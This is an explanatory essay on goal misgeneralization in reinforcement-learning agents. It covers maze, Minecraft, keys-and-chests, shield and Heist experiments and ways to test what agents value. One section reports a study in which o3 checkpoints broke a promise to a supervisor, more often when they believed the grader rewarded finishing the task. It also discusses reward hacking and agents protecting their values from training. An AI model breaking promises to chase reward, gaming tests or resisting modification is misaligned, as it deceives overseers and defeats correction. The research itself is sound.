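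The effect of variety in training depends on what varies. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on levels that a program generated afresh, but the agents still learned proxies, because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Placing the coin elsewhere in even a few levels helped a great deal. The proxy was harder to remove in a maze, where the researchers trained agents to find cheese placed at random within a region in the top right corner, and varied the size of the region. Larger regions made the agents better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they kept using its usual location as a guide until the region was quite large. If a proxy persisted through frequent failures that lost the agent a lot of reward, that would be evidence against the view that variety removes proxies. The maze result is partial evidence of this kind.

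Even when training on varied layouts works, it may not leave the agent with a single goal. The network could learn to pursue keys only when it sees a locked door. Shard theory predicts this kind of context-dependent motive, but in all these layouts the agent would behave like one that wants only the gem. Distinguishing the two agents would require a situation unlike those layouts, such as a locked door with an open gap beside it.

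Training might also lead an agent to value the goal because storing one goal and a general way of planning might take up less of the network than storing a separate drive for every useful step. According to this argument, training tends to favour solutions that take up less of the network because more combinations of settings implement them. The saving is doubtful for a single grid, since five simple attractions (to the key, the open door, the right-hand room, the corner and the gem) may take up less of the network than a planner. Over thousands of different tasks, however, each new list of drives adds to the total, while the same planner can serve them all.

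Critics of this argument reply that planning afresh at every move is slow, and that a network with a fixed number of layers can do only so much computation before it has to act. It would do better to store the results of past planning, and stored results can look much like drives. It is also unclear whether training favours compact solutions in the sense the argument requires. An experiment could train agents on the same varied tasks under increasing pressure towards simplicity. If the agents still made detours for the same number of things, the compactness argument would be much weaker.

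*Value systematization*, an essay on how an AI's values might become coherent, describes how an agent could come to represent its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Its human example is utilitarianism, in which people who start with ordinary moral intuitions come to care mainly about welfare and treat other concerns as ways of promoting it. A terminal value can then become an instrumental one. Conservatism, the tendency to preserve existing values, works against this. It arises partly because gradient descent changes a network's parameters only a little at a time.

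This process may not lead the agent to value the goal. An agent that values keys, doors and gems might come to value only reaching the gem, but it might instead value interacting with every object, which also covers all three. The essay also describes the reverse process, concretization. Suppose an AI that values acquiring resources is trained further in an environment where money is the only resource. Valuing money then earns as much reward as valuing resources in general, and if it is simpler, it may replace the broader value. By the same reasoning, an agent that began with a general aim could end up valuing one particular step.

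The last argument for expecting an agent to value the goal is that a capable agent can work out the steps whenever it needs them. A good planner with a map will fetch the key if there is a locked door and ignore it otherwise, so valuing the key for its own sake adds nothing. A commenter replying to Udell used this argument to object to the whole test programme. The commenter expected that if shard theory is false, it is because smarter models stop pursuing the proxies they learned early in training and aim at other things. Machine-learning researchers already expect weak models to follow rough proxies, so finding this in CoinRun would hardly support shard theory in particular.

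This objection is serious because a result from one weak agent can't show how values change with ability. Shard theorists reply that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice when training threatened the things it already valued and would try to protect them. But this requires an agent that understands its own training and can influence it, and game-playing agents do neither. The direct test is to train a series of increasingly capable agents on the same tasks and count the proxies each one makes a detour for. A fall towards zero would be strong evidence against shard theory, while a steady or rising count would be hard to reconcile with the claim that capable agents end up valuing only the goal.

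### Does any agent aim at reward itself?

The goal so far has been the gem, but some researchers expect a capable agent to aim at the reward signal instead. Shard theorists have disputed this since 2022. They argue that reward shapes the network during training but need not be something the trained agent wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) credits Turner with the related point that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward at all. Pope similarly observed in the *AXRP* interview that training minimized GPT-4's prediction errors, but that minimizing them isn't GPT-4's goal.

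Training selects for agents that get high reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the gem is the only red object in the grid, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success but produced people who mostly care about other things.

Critics answer that a lot depends on the algorithm and on what the agent can observe. Suppose a simple network is trained to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. It learns to choose left, and if the experimenter stops training and moves the reward to the right lever, it still chooses left. Suppose a second network has memory, receives a record of its past rewards, and is trained through many such changes. The next time the reward moves, this network may choose wrongly five times and then switch levers, even though its weights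 are now fixed. The same kind of policy-gradient algorithm can train both networks, but only the one with memory switches levers when the reward moves. Programs such as AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, also search through possible futures for moves with the best predicted result.

The grid and CoinRun agents can't detect reward when they act, so they can't pursue it. This narrows the disagreement to agents that can observe or predict reward. These agents might pursue it, and experiments are needed to establish whether they do. One test is to move the reward away from the task. If the agents reliably followed the reward, the view that reward is never the target would be wrong. If they knew the reward had moved and kept doing the task, the opposing view would be wrong.

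Language models belong to the second group. They have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so they can already think about reward, and training can strengthen those thoughts. Højmark and colleagues tested this on versions of OpenAI's model o3 that were saved during reinforcement learning and had no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores the model's outputs. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set implied the reverse. Each copy then promised a supervisor not to use a tool that the task required. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and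 24% of the time, respectively.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning made the model's behaviour more sensitive to its beliefs about what earns reward. It doesn't establish that the model values reward for its own sake, because the researchers' definition also includes models that seek approval as a means to other ends, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several similar motivations are at least comparably plausible. Cheating that earns reward doesn't establish that a model values reward either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the shorter account by Højmark and colleagues, gives the example of a model that always skips difficult software tests out of a narrow learned habit, without reasoning about reward.

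The study also shows a limit to the argument from variety. Training in rooms where keys lead to no reward will weaken an agent's attachment to keys, but designers can't build a training situation in which correctly anticipating the reward fails to earn it. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that more varied training alone will remove reward-seeking.

The table compares the predictions for agents competent enough to show what they value. The last column applies only to agents that can observe or predict reward.

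| Change | If it values the steps | If it values the destination | If it values reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step becomes useless | It still makes detours for the key | It ignores the key once it registers that the door has gone | It ignores the key unless it expects a reward for it |
| The destination is supplied at the start | It may fetch a nearby key before taking the gem | It takes the gem at once | It takes the gem if it expects a reward for it |
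| Training is more varied | It loses motives that often prove costly, or limits them to certain contexts | It pursues fewer proxies | It goes on seeking reward, which pays in every layout |
| The agent is more capable | It keeps its early motives and may protect them | It works out the steps as needed and drops early proxies | It predicts more accurately what will earn reward |

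## The Minecraft agent that was given diamonds

Karolis Ramanauskas, a reinforcement-learning researcher, ran the informal Minecraft test that Udell cited. According to Udell, OpenAI's agent started a game with a full stack of diamonds but began punching trees and crafting basic tools instead of turning the diamonds into as many pickaxes as possible. Udell counted this in favour of theories on which agents value the steps, but noted that training had also rewarded the intermediate steps and that the agent was so unreliable that it might just have been blundering. Even without these problems, Udell thought the test would provide only one bit of evidence, enough to double the odds of one hypothesis against another.

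Udell's few sentences seem to be the only published account of the test. They don't give the number of runs, the rest of the starting inventory, which tools the agent made, or whether it ever made a diamond pickaxe. Ramanauskas, who now publishes as Karolis Jucys, co-wrote *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024), which describes several similar tests of the same agent, but not this one.

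### An imitator trained further by reward

OpenAI published the agent in June 2022. Baker and colleagues first trained it to imitate the 70,000 hours of video, then trained it on a subset showing the first minutes of new games, and finally had it play about 1.4 million ten-minute games with reinforcement learning. By the end it made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games, collected diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Paid players given the same goal did these things in 57%, 15% and 12% of games, respectively.

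Imitation had to come first because the agent plays with a mouse and keyboard. To chop one log, it must hold the attack button for three seconds, or 60 actions in a row. An untrained agent that pressed the button at random half the time would manage this once in 2⁶⁰ attempts. A network that had never seen the videos didn't learn to collect logs reliably through reinforcement.

### Points for every step

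Imitation alone did not produce diamond pickaxes either, so Baker and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded the agent for each item in the sequence, up to the number they estimated a person would gather on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

| Item | Number rewarded | Points each | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Planks | 20 | 1/20 | 1 |
| Stick | 16 | 1/16 | 1 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
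| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 11 | 1/11 | 1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Furnace | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coal | 5 | 2/5 | 2 |
| Torch | 16 | 1/8 | 2 |
| Iron ore | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Iron ingot | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| **Everything before diamonds** | | | **24** |
| Diamond | no limit | 8/3 | |
| Diamond pickaxe | no limit | 8 | |

An agent that collects every item up to the iron pickaxe, then collects three diamonds and makes one diamond pickaxe, earns 24 + 8 + 8 = 40 points. Only 2.5% of games got as far as the diamond pickaxe, and the average score at the end of training was about 25 points. If each successful game produced one diamond pickaxe, these pickaxes contributed 0.025 × 8 = 0.2 points to that average, so the item the task is named after supplied less than 1% of the reward.

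Discounting further reduced the diamond pickaxe's influence on the opening moves. Even the agent's fastest one, which Udell put at four minutes, or 4,800 actions, added only 8 × 0.999⁴⁸⁰⁰ = 0.07 to the return at the start, less than a log chopped in the first few seconds. Only one game in forty produced a diamond pickaxe, so its average contribution was much smaller. The agent learned to start with a tree almost entirely because wood and simple tools earned points soon afterwards.

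Unlike potential-based shaping, this scheme never takes the points back, so an agent that maximized the reward would value a first wooden pickaxe for its own sake. The diamond test can't support shard theory's more surprising prediction that agents come to value steps that earned no reward. It also can't distinguish an agent that values wood from one that aims at reinforcement, since chopping wood brings reinforcement.

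Earning the points for one step quickly could make the next step harder. Baker and colleagues explain that the quickest way to earn points for cobblestone is to make a wooden pickaxe and dig straight down, leaving the crafting table behind. But the agent needs a table to make the stone pickaxe, so it does better overall if it picks the table up first.

### A pickaxe also needs wood

Suppose the agent started with 64 diamonds and nothing else. It could not have made a diamond pickaxe immediately, whatever it valued. The recipe takes two sticks as well as three diamonds and requires a crafting table, so the agent would first need wood.

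The 64 diamonds are enough for 21 pickaxes, with one diamond left over. At 8 points each, the pickaxes would be worth 168 points, seven times the total for everything before diamonds. Making them requires 42 sticks and a crafting table. Two planks make four sticks, so the agent needs 22 planks for the sticks and four for the table, a total of 26. One log makes four planks, so it needs seven logs.

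An agent that cares only about diamond pickaxes should therefore start by punching a tree, because it needs two logs to make its first pickaxe. Jucys and colleagues report that in ordinary games the agent goes to the nearest tree, chops four logs and starts crafting. Four logs make 16 planks, enough for a table and 24 sticks, and 24 sticks are enough for twelve diamond pickaxes. The agent could follow its usual opening exactly and still be on an efficient route to 96 points.

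Once an agent that already has diamonds also has a crafting table and some sticks, it should make a diamond pickaxe if that is what it wants. In ordinary play, it would need a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron, and an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds, but a player who already has diamonds needs none of these tools. If the "basic tools" in Udell's account included wooden and stone pickaxes, and the agent made them before any diamond pickaxe, that is much better evidence than the punched trees.

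The points for a wooden pickaxe don't explain making it before the diamond one. Suppose the agent is at the table with enough materials for one pickaxe of each kind, and each takes three seconds, or 60 actions, to make. The discount over three seconds is 0.999⁶⁰ = 0.94. Counting from the moment it finishes the first tool, the agent gets 8 + 0.94 × 1 = 8.94 if it makes the diamond pickaxe first, and 1 + 0.94 × 8 = 8.53 if it makes the wooden one first. An agent that maximized its training return would therefore make the diamond pickaxe first and the wooden one later. Making the wooden one first would serve neither the final goal nor the reward. An agent that did so might value the wooden pickaxe beyond the points it earned, but it might also be repeating a familiar sequence or have failed to notice the diamonds.

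### Falling back on human play

The agent had a particular reason to repeat a familiar sequence. During reinforcement, Baker and colleagues penalized it for moving away from the model that had only imitated people. The penalty was

ρ × KL(π₀, π)

where π₀ is the imitating policy, π is the policy in training, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much their action probabilities differ. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The weight ρ started at 0.2 and shrank by a factor of 0.9995 after each of about 4,000 rounds of training, which left it at roughly 0.03. The pull towards human play weakened but never disappeared.

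The penalty was meant to stop the agent forgetting skills before it could use them. Without it, the agent learned to collect logs and make planks, sticks and crafting tables, but got no further. The team also intended the penalty to make the agent copy the imitating model wherever all its actions seemed equally good.

A new game with a stack of diamonds may be such a situation. In ordinary play the agent needs an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds, so it would have held all the simpler tools before it held a diamond. Reinforcement therefore gave it almost no experience of having diamonds without having had those tools. The videos may have included some examples, but most people starting a new survival game have no diamonds and go looking for wood. An agent that copies them will punch a tree, even if it doesn't value trees after reinforcement.

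The agent also has little information about where it is in the task, since it remembers only 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, of a ten-minute game. Jucys and colleagues suggest that it may work out its next step partly from the items on screen. For example, a stone pickaxe with no iron pickaxe beside it would mean it is time to look for iron. They found that the agent copes when items are in unusual slots, including slots it sees only with the inventory open, and think it probably also uses memories of a few key moments. If it does rely on items as cues, an inventory with no pickaxe normally means the game has just begun, and the diamonds may not override that cue. The agent would not see diamonds in a hidden slot until it opened its inventory.

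### How far a few runs can mislead

A later test shows that a single game can be misleading. Jucys and colleagues wanted to know what prompts the agent to make a crafting table, so they started it with enough logs to make one. In the first game, the agent ran around, opened its inventory, picked up the logs with the mouse, dropped them and went to find trees. From that game alone, one might have concluded that the agent prefers chopping wood to having it. But when the researchers tried to film the behaviour, they needed more than 500 further games to see it again. In most of the others, the agent turned the logs into planks and went on with the task.

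When the researchers gave the agent four logs, it usually skipped chopping. This seems to count against the idea that it values chopping for its own sake, but four logs is the number it normally has after its first tree, so a fixed rule such as "with four logs, start crafting" would produce the same behaviour. The diamond test doesn't place the agent at a familiar point in the sequence, so the two results can differ without showing anything about which items it values.

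Another of their tests comes closer to a direct choice between the steps and the goal. They gave the agent an iron pickaxe and put it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. A diamond earns 8/3 points and a log 1/8, a ratio of about 21 to 1. The agent chose the tree in the first game and the ore in the second. Jucys and colleagues call such observations anecdotes and say they reveal little without hundreds or even thousands of games.

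The results vary because the network outputs a probability for each action and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. With a tree directly ahead, the probability of attacking is often above 99.99%, but in less clear situations the agent may turn left in one game and right in the next. Small differences early in a game can lead it to different parts of the map. If Ramanauskas ran the diamond test only a few times, the agent's behaviour could have been typical or as rare as the dropped logs.

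More games with the same agent would establish how that agent behaves, but not how reinforcement affects agents in general, because Baker and colleagues ran each version of their training only once. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) measured how much an agent's behaviour can depend on the random seed, the number that determines a network's initial settings and the levels it trains on. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, then offered each a choice between a yellow gem and a line of another colour.

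With a red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as in Langosco and colleagues' original experiment, but several had no preference. With a green line, many preferred the line and others still preferred the gem, though most reached the objects efficiently. The researchers trace much of this variation to whether an agent had learned to detect yellow through the image's red or green channel, since a screen makes yellow by mixing the two. Training didn't favour either method strongly enough for all the agents to learn it. A second Minecraft agent trained with a different random seed might likewise do something else with its diamonds.

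### A repaired test

An experimenter should first check that the agent can make a diamond pickaxe from the items in the test. The agent made the pickaxe in only about one in eight of the games in which it collected diamonds, compared with four in five for the paid players. Some of the agent's failures must come from finding fewer than three diamonds or running out of time, but it may also be bad at crafting the pickaxe.

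To check, the experimenter could put the agent somewhere without trees, with 64 diamonds, 42 sticks and a crafting table. If it doesn't make pickaxes there, its failure to make them in a forest isn't evidence of what it values. The experimenter could then give it the stone and iron pickaxes it would normally have by this point. If it now makes a diamond pickaxe, it has the skill but depends on the familiar inventory, and removing the tools one at a time would show which ones it relies on.

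If the agent passes, the real test gives it the same items and puts a tree nearby. It no longer needs wood for any of the 21 pickaxes, and the points for logs don't justify going to the tree first. Chopping one log takes three seconds and earns 0.125 points, but delaying a single pickaxe by three seconds loses 8 × (1 − 0.94), or almost 0.5 points. An agent that values only pickaxes and an agent that maximizes the training return should both craft first, whereas in the original test both had to go to the tree.

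Running the same test on the model from before reinforcement would show how much of the behaviour comes from imitation. Baker and colleagues released both versions. If the earlier model goes to the tree just as often, there is no reason to credit the habit to reinforcement. Wooden pickaxes are more useful for this comparison, because the earlier model collects logs and makes planks, sticks and tables but doesn't make pickaxes. Jucys and colleagues estimate 15 minutes of processor time per game, so 500 games with each version would take about 250 hours.

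Neither version solves the problem that the steps were rewarded too. That requires a control agent that earns points only for the final item. Such an agent is hard to train when the item is a diamond pickaxe, because the model that reinforcement learning starts from would almost never make one and so would rarely receive a reward to learn from. Starting some training games with diamonds in the inventory would help, but the agent would then have practised the situation that the test is supposed to make unfamiliar.

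A shorter task avoids this. Baker and colleagues also trained a model to imitate people building simple houses, and it sometimes makes wooden and stone tools without reinforcement learning. An experimenter could train one copy of that model with a reward only for making a stone pickaxe, and another with extra rewards for the logs, planks, sticks, table, wooden pickaxe and cobblestone along the way. Both would need a wooden pickaxe in training, because players can't mine cobblestone without one. In the test, both would start with cobblestone, sticks, a crafting table and spare planks, so they could make a wooden pickaxe but wouldn't need one.

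The experimenter would record which pickaxe each agent makes first, leaving out games in which it makes neither. Suppose the original model makes the wooden one first in 40% of games, the agent with the single reward in 60%, and the agent with points for every step in 80%. With 500 games each, these figures would be accurate to within about four percentage points. Reinforcement for the stone pickaxe alone would have made the useless step more common, and the extra points would have made it more common still. If the single-reward agent's figure were 10% instead, reinforcement would have taught it to skip the step once it had cobblestone. The experimenter would also train several copies of each agent with different seeds to check whether the difference was an accident of one training run.

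Testing an agent that never imitated people would remove the remaining influence of the videos. *Scientific American* covered one candidate, Google DeepMind's Dreamer, which learned to collect diamonds without videos. Jucys objects that the DreamerV3 version played a much easier game, with ready-made action sequences and blocks that break instantly, and still found a diamond in only 0.4% of its games. Instant breaking is a particular problem for this test, because an agent that can chop a log in one action loses almost nothing by chopping it.

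## Tests that make a step useless

The stone-pickaxe experiment would let an agent make a wooden pickaxe it no longer needed. Researchers have run tests of this kind in simpler games, with agents that never earned points for the step itself. If these agents still give something up to take the step, the reward function can't be the direct cause, though it could be in Minecraft.

### What such a test needs

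The experimenter keeps the step available but removes its contribution to the reward, makes the change visible to the agent, and measures whether the agent still gives up time or reward to take it. The key-and-gem grid without its door is one example. The design also suits language-model agents, where the useless step might be asking a question whose answer the model already has.

The count needs a baseline, because agents in these games pick things up by walking over them. One baseline is how often the agent crosses the same square when the object is hidden from it. Shah, Varma and colleagues did something similar when they repeated the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). Their agent earned almost the same reward when it couldn't see the coin, so it had probably been getting its coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues also used a baseline of this kind, and found that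 their agent missed the coin less often than an agent that ignored it completely would have.

Suppose a grid agent plays 200 layouts without a door and fetches the key in 140 of them. When the experimenter hides the key, the agent crosses the key's square in only 10 games, so accidental crossings explain few of the 140 pickups. The agent could still be fetching the key because it mistakenly expects a door, so the experimenter also has to check that it walks straight through the gap when there is no key.

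It can be hard to make a step completely useless. A spare key is useless only if nothing later in the game needs opening, and a shield is useless only if no more attackers will come. An agent that collects them even when they are useless may be preparing for locks or attackers that were common in training.

### Keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues based one of their games on an idea Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019. The agent moves around a maze that contains keys and chests. Any key opens any chest, and opening a chest uses up the key. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for picking up keys.

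In Barnett's training mazes, chests would be plentiful and keys scarce. An agent could do well there by going from key to key, because it would nearly always run into a chest on the way. The test maze would have many keys and few chests, and would be much larger than any the agent had trained on. If the agent found its way around and picked up many keys but opened few chests, it would be competently pursuing the wrong thing. Barnett compared this with the human craving for calories, which evolved when calories were scarce and can do harm now that they are plentiful.

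As a control, Barnett also proposed comparing the trained agent with two hand-written programs, one that collects keys as efficiently as possible and one that opens chests as efficiently as possible, to see which it resembles. The comparison is needed because an agent that cares only about chests still has to collect some keys and will step on others by accident. Suppose a maze has ten keys and three chests, and the chest-opening program picks up five keys on average because two extra keys tend to lie on its route. A trained agent that picks up nine keys has probably shown a special interest in them, but one that picks up five has not.

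A reader of the proposal doubted that the test would work on an agent that could see the whole maze. Such an agent could easily learn to go to the nearest key and then the nearest chest, which works well in both kinds of maze. The reader thought an agent that saw only the squares around it would be more likely to collect surplus keys, because it would learn to pick up every key it saw and would see keys constantly in the test.

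Langosco and colleagues trained their agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. The researchers describe its objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

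This describes what they saw the agent do. The only measurement they give for this game is average return, which was much lower in the test mazes than in the training mazes. They don't report how many surplus keys the agent collected or in what share of games it collected them, and they don't report running Barnett's control. The fall in return can't replace those figures, because an agent that collected every key and then opened every chest would earn the same reward as one that ignored the surplus, as long as it had time to finish. The return may have fallen because the agent ran out of time, got stuck chasing the displayed keys, or had little practice at reaching chests in mazes where they were scarce.

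Chasing the displayed keys did nothing to help the agent open chests, so it looks like an attraction to anything that resembles a key. But it also suggests that the agent misunderstood the part of the screen that shows how many keys it has. If the agent couldn't read this display, it had no easy way to tell that it already had enough keys, so the test didn't make it clear to the agent that more keys were useless.

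### Whether surplus keys cost the agent anything

Collecting too many keys may also reduce the return so little that the agent had no reason to stop. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so a four-move detour lowers the return from everything that follows by 0.4%, compared with about a third at the grid's factor of 0.9. At 0.999, even 40 wasted moves lower it by only 4%. An agent that cared only about chests but planned its route a little carelessly could easily waste that many.

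Some apparently unnecessary keys are also worth collecting. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, point out that an agent may do best to pick up another key first if this delays the next chest only slightly and lets it open later chests much sooner. Suppose an agent in a corridor holds one key. A second key lies one square behind it, and two chests stand five and six squares ahead. If the agent steps back for the second key, it opens the chests on its seventh and eighth moves. If it goes straight ahead, it opens the first chest on its fifth move but must then return for the other key, so it opens the second on its eighteenth. Stepping back gives a higher return with either discount factor.

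An agent that already has a key and walks away from a chest to fetch another may be acting entirely for the sake of the chests, because a key is surplus only when the agent already holds enough for all the chests it can still open. Counting only the keys it goes out of its way to collect after that point would be a much better measure of whether it values keys for themselves than counting all of them.

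Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the game in a way that deals with some of these problems. Their training mazes had three keys and ten chests, and their test mazes had ten keys and three chests, so at least seven of the keys were useless. The agent saw the whole maze. The keys it held appeared in a separate part of its input, so it was less likely to confuse them with keys in the maze. An episode lasted at most 128 moves, so an agent that wasted 40 of them could lose the whole reward for a chest instead of 4% of it.

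Agents trained only on mazes with many chests still earned lower returns in the test than agents trained on mazes like those in the test. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report that the agents trained on many chests also scored well on the proxy goal, which in this game gives points for keys as well as chests. An agent doesn't seem to need a restricted view to overvalue keys, contrary to what the reader of Barnett's proposal expected.

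The comparison with agents trained on the test mazes partly serves the purpose of Barnett's chest-opening program, because it shows what return to expect from an agent that has learned the task. The team also had a program that calculated the best possible return in each maze, but used it to choose training mazes. It had no program that simply collected keys, and its main comparison is between returns, not numbers of surplus keys. If an agent used to having ten chests nearby gets a lower return when there are only three, part of the reason may be that it is worse at reaching them.

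The team also added mazes with many keys to the training set, in proportions from 0.001% to 10%. Returns in the test stayed low until the proportion reached about 10%. In the CoinRun experiments of Langosco and colleagues, by contrast, 2% was enough to make a large difference.

A theorem in the paper by Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows why a small proportion may not be enough, given that training rarely finds exactly the best policy. Suppose the return in each maze is between 0 and 1, and training finds some policy whose average return is within 0.02 of the best. If 1% of the mazes distinguish the proxy from the real goal, a policy that pursues the proxy and scores 0 in those mazes loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may settle on it.

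The average loss is even smaller if pursuing the proxy only slightly reduces the return in each affected maze. If collecting surplus keys reduces the return by 4% in 1% of the mazes, it lowers the average return by only about 0.04%. This small effect makes it harder to show that an agent values surplus keys, but it also makes it easier for such a value to survive training.

Training the agent in mazes where pursuing the proxy lowers its return should then stop it from pursuing the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with an algorithm that selected the training mazes in which the agent fell furthest short of the best possible return. When the algorithm could calculate that shortfall exactly and make small changes to the mazes, the agents learned the intended goal even when only 0.001% of the original mazes had many keys. When it had to estimate the best return from the agent's own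 past results, the same method did worse in keys and chests than choosing mazes at random. An agent rarely does well by chance in a maze with few chests, so the algorithm underestimated how much better the agent could have done. The successful runs show that the same kind of network can learn to handle both kinds of maze.

### Shields after the monsters have gone

Shah and colleagues tested a step with a larger downside for the agent. On a 14-by-14 grid, the agent gains a point for each apple it picks up and loses a point each time a monster runs into it. If the agent is carrying a shield, the collision destroys the monster and the shield, and the agent loses no points. Picking up a shield earns no points. The grid starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. Monsters chase the agent and sometimes move twice in one turn, so it can't rely on outrunning them. The best policy is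 to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them on episodes of 200 steps. They trained ten agents for each length with different random seeds, left out the best and the worst, and ran each of the other eight for 100 episodes. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on the shortest episodes had little experience of a grid without them. In the longer test episodes, agents often destroyed all the monsters, which made shields useless from then on.

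The agents trained on 25 steps kept seeking out shields and collected fewer apples than the agents trained on 200 steps. The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters had gone, both groups picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent that moved at random, which suggests these agents stepped on shields only by accident.

This comparison has better controls than the keys-and-chests experiment. All the agents had the same rewards and grid, and differed only in whether their episodes lasted long enough for shields to become useless. The random agent provides a baseline for accidental pickups. The downside of collecting shields is also clearer, because it leaves less time to collect apples, which are worth a point each.

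The agents trained on short episodes responded somewhat to the change. Shah and colleagues place these agents' behaviour in the middle of a range from always preferring shields to preferring them only when monsters are present. The published figures are averages over eight agents, so they may not reflect what any one agent values. Perhaps each agent became somewhat less interested in shields, or perhaps some lost interest completely and others carried on as before.

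It is also unclear whether the agents could tell that shields were no longer useful. They could see the entire grid and that it had no monsters, but nothing in their short training episodes could have taught them that monsters wouldn't come back. An agent that wrongly expected monsters to return might sensibly stock up on shields while wanting them only as a means.

An agent in this game can hold at most ten shields, so an eleventh gives it no extra protection. If an agent with ten shields still gives up apples to reach another, it isn't stocking up. Shah and colleagues don't separately report shields collected at the limit, but anyone who repeats the experiment could count them.

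Another experiment by Shah and colleagues shows that an agent can receive clear evidence that a step has stopped working and still not use it. In a three-dimensional world, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that it doesn't know at the start. During training, a partner sometimes visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. The researchers then paired the agent with a partner that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent lost points for each wrong visit, and its input included the rewards it had just received. It kept following the partner and losing points, although standing still would have been better.

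The information was available, but the partners in training had been reliable, so the agent had not needed to learn to check them against its own rewards. For the same reason, an agent shown a grid without monsters may not treat their absence as relevant to shields.

### A gem without locks

Langosco and colleagues adapted their keys-and-chests game from Heist, a maze game in which the agent has to reach a gem. A master's student at the University of Cape Town and several collaborators used Heist itself to study how an agent chooses between targets. A level can have up to three locks, opened by blue, green and red keys. When all three are present, the agent needs the keys in that order to reach the gem. Some levels have no keys or locks, so the agent can go straight to the gem. The Cape Town researchers trained a small neural network on the game for about 800 million steps, by which time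 its average reward was 9.99 out of 10.

They then built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and put the three keys and the gem in its four arms, one in each. The agent could go directly to any of them. It took the blue key first about 93% of the time. An agent that picked an arm at random would do so 25% of the time, and an agent that valued only the gem would go straight to the gem.

The agent could reach a gem that had no locks in front of it, since it had done so in training. But if it used the same discount factor as the keys-and-chests agent, a ten-move detour to fetch the key would lower its return by only 1%.

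The agent's preference for the blue key is evidence against two explanations. An agent that valued keys in general would have little reason to prefer one colour and would probably take the closest key. An agent that valued steps more the sooner they led to reward would prefer the red key, which it uses last before reaching the gem. The agent might value the blue key most because it had collected that one most often, since the game adds keys in a fixed order, so levels with a single lock have a blue key. But a learned sequence of blue, green, red and gem would explain the result just as well, and would not require the agent to value any of the keys.

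The agent may also have failed to detect that the locks were missing, even though the whole maze was visible. In ordinary Heist levels, every key comes with a matching lock, so the agent can decide whether to fetch a key without checking for the lock. It had never encountered a maze with keys but no locks, and the absence of locks may not have affected its choice.

### Changing the target inside the network

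The Cape Town researchers also looked at how the network represents its target. The network's first five layers are convolutional, which means they look for patterns at every position in an image. Each layer has several channels, and each channel produces a grid of numbers, called activations, that roughly follows the layout of the maze.

The researchers placed each of the four objects in turn at the end of the same T-shaped maze and recorded the network's activations as the agent moved towards it. They found that the network used the same channels for all four objects, but at different overall levels. The average activations for the different objects rose and fell together as the agent moved, with a correlation of about 0.96 in the third layer and 0.93 in the fourth. An earlier study of an agent whose only target was a piece of cheese had found channels that responded specifically to the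 cheese.

If the overall level indicates the target, changing the level should change where the agent goes. The researchers tested this in the cross-shaped maze by adding the same number to every activation in a layer.

| Layer | Number added | Object | Share of trials in which the agent went for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 0 | Blue key | 93% |
| Fourth | +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
| Fourth | −5.8 | Red key | 52% |
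| Second | +0.30 | Red key | 75% |
| Second | +0.40 | Gem | 12% |

Changes to the first layer sent the agent to the gem in up to 50% of trials. It could usually still find its way around, although very large changes made it more likely to collect nothing. The researchers could not predict which value would send the agent to which object, so they had to try a range.

The researchers found a likely explanation by following the activations through complete games. Activations were strongly negative over the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and moved close to zero once the agent had collected the object there. In one fourth-layer channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of a game to −0.8 near the end. Adding a positive number to all the activations at the start therefore makes them resemble those of a later stage, when the agent has already used the blue key and needs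 the green one. The researchers are unsure why adding a negative number sends the agent to the red key.

One test of the explanation set the activations for chosen regions of the maze to zero, leaving the maze itself unchanged and the agent free to walk anywhere. When the activations for three arms of the cross were set to zero, the agent went to the remaining arm every time. It avoided the altered arms whichever objects they contained, so the activations seem to mark places worth visiting rather than particular objects. Altering 13 of the 32 channels in a layer was enough to produce the effect.

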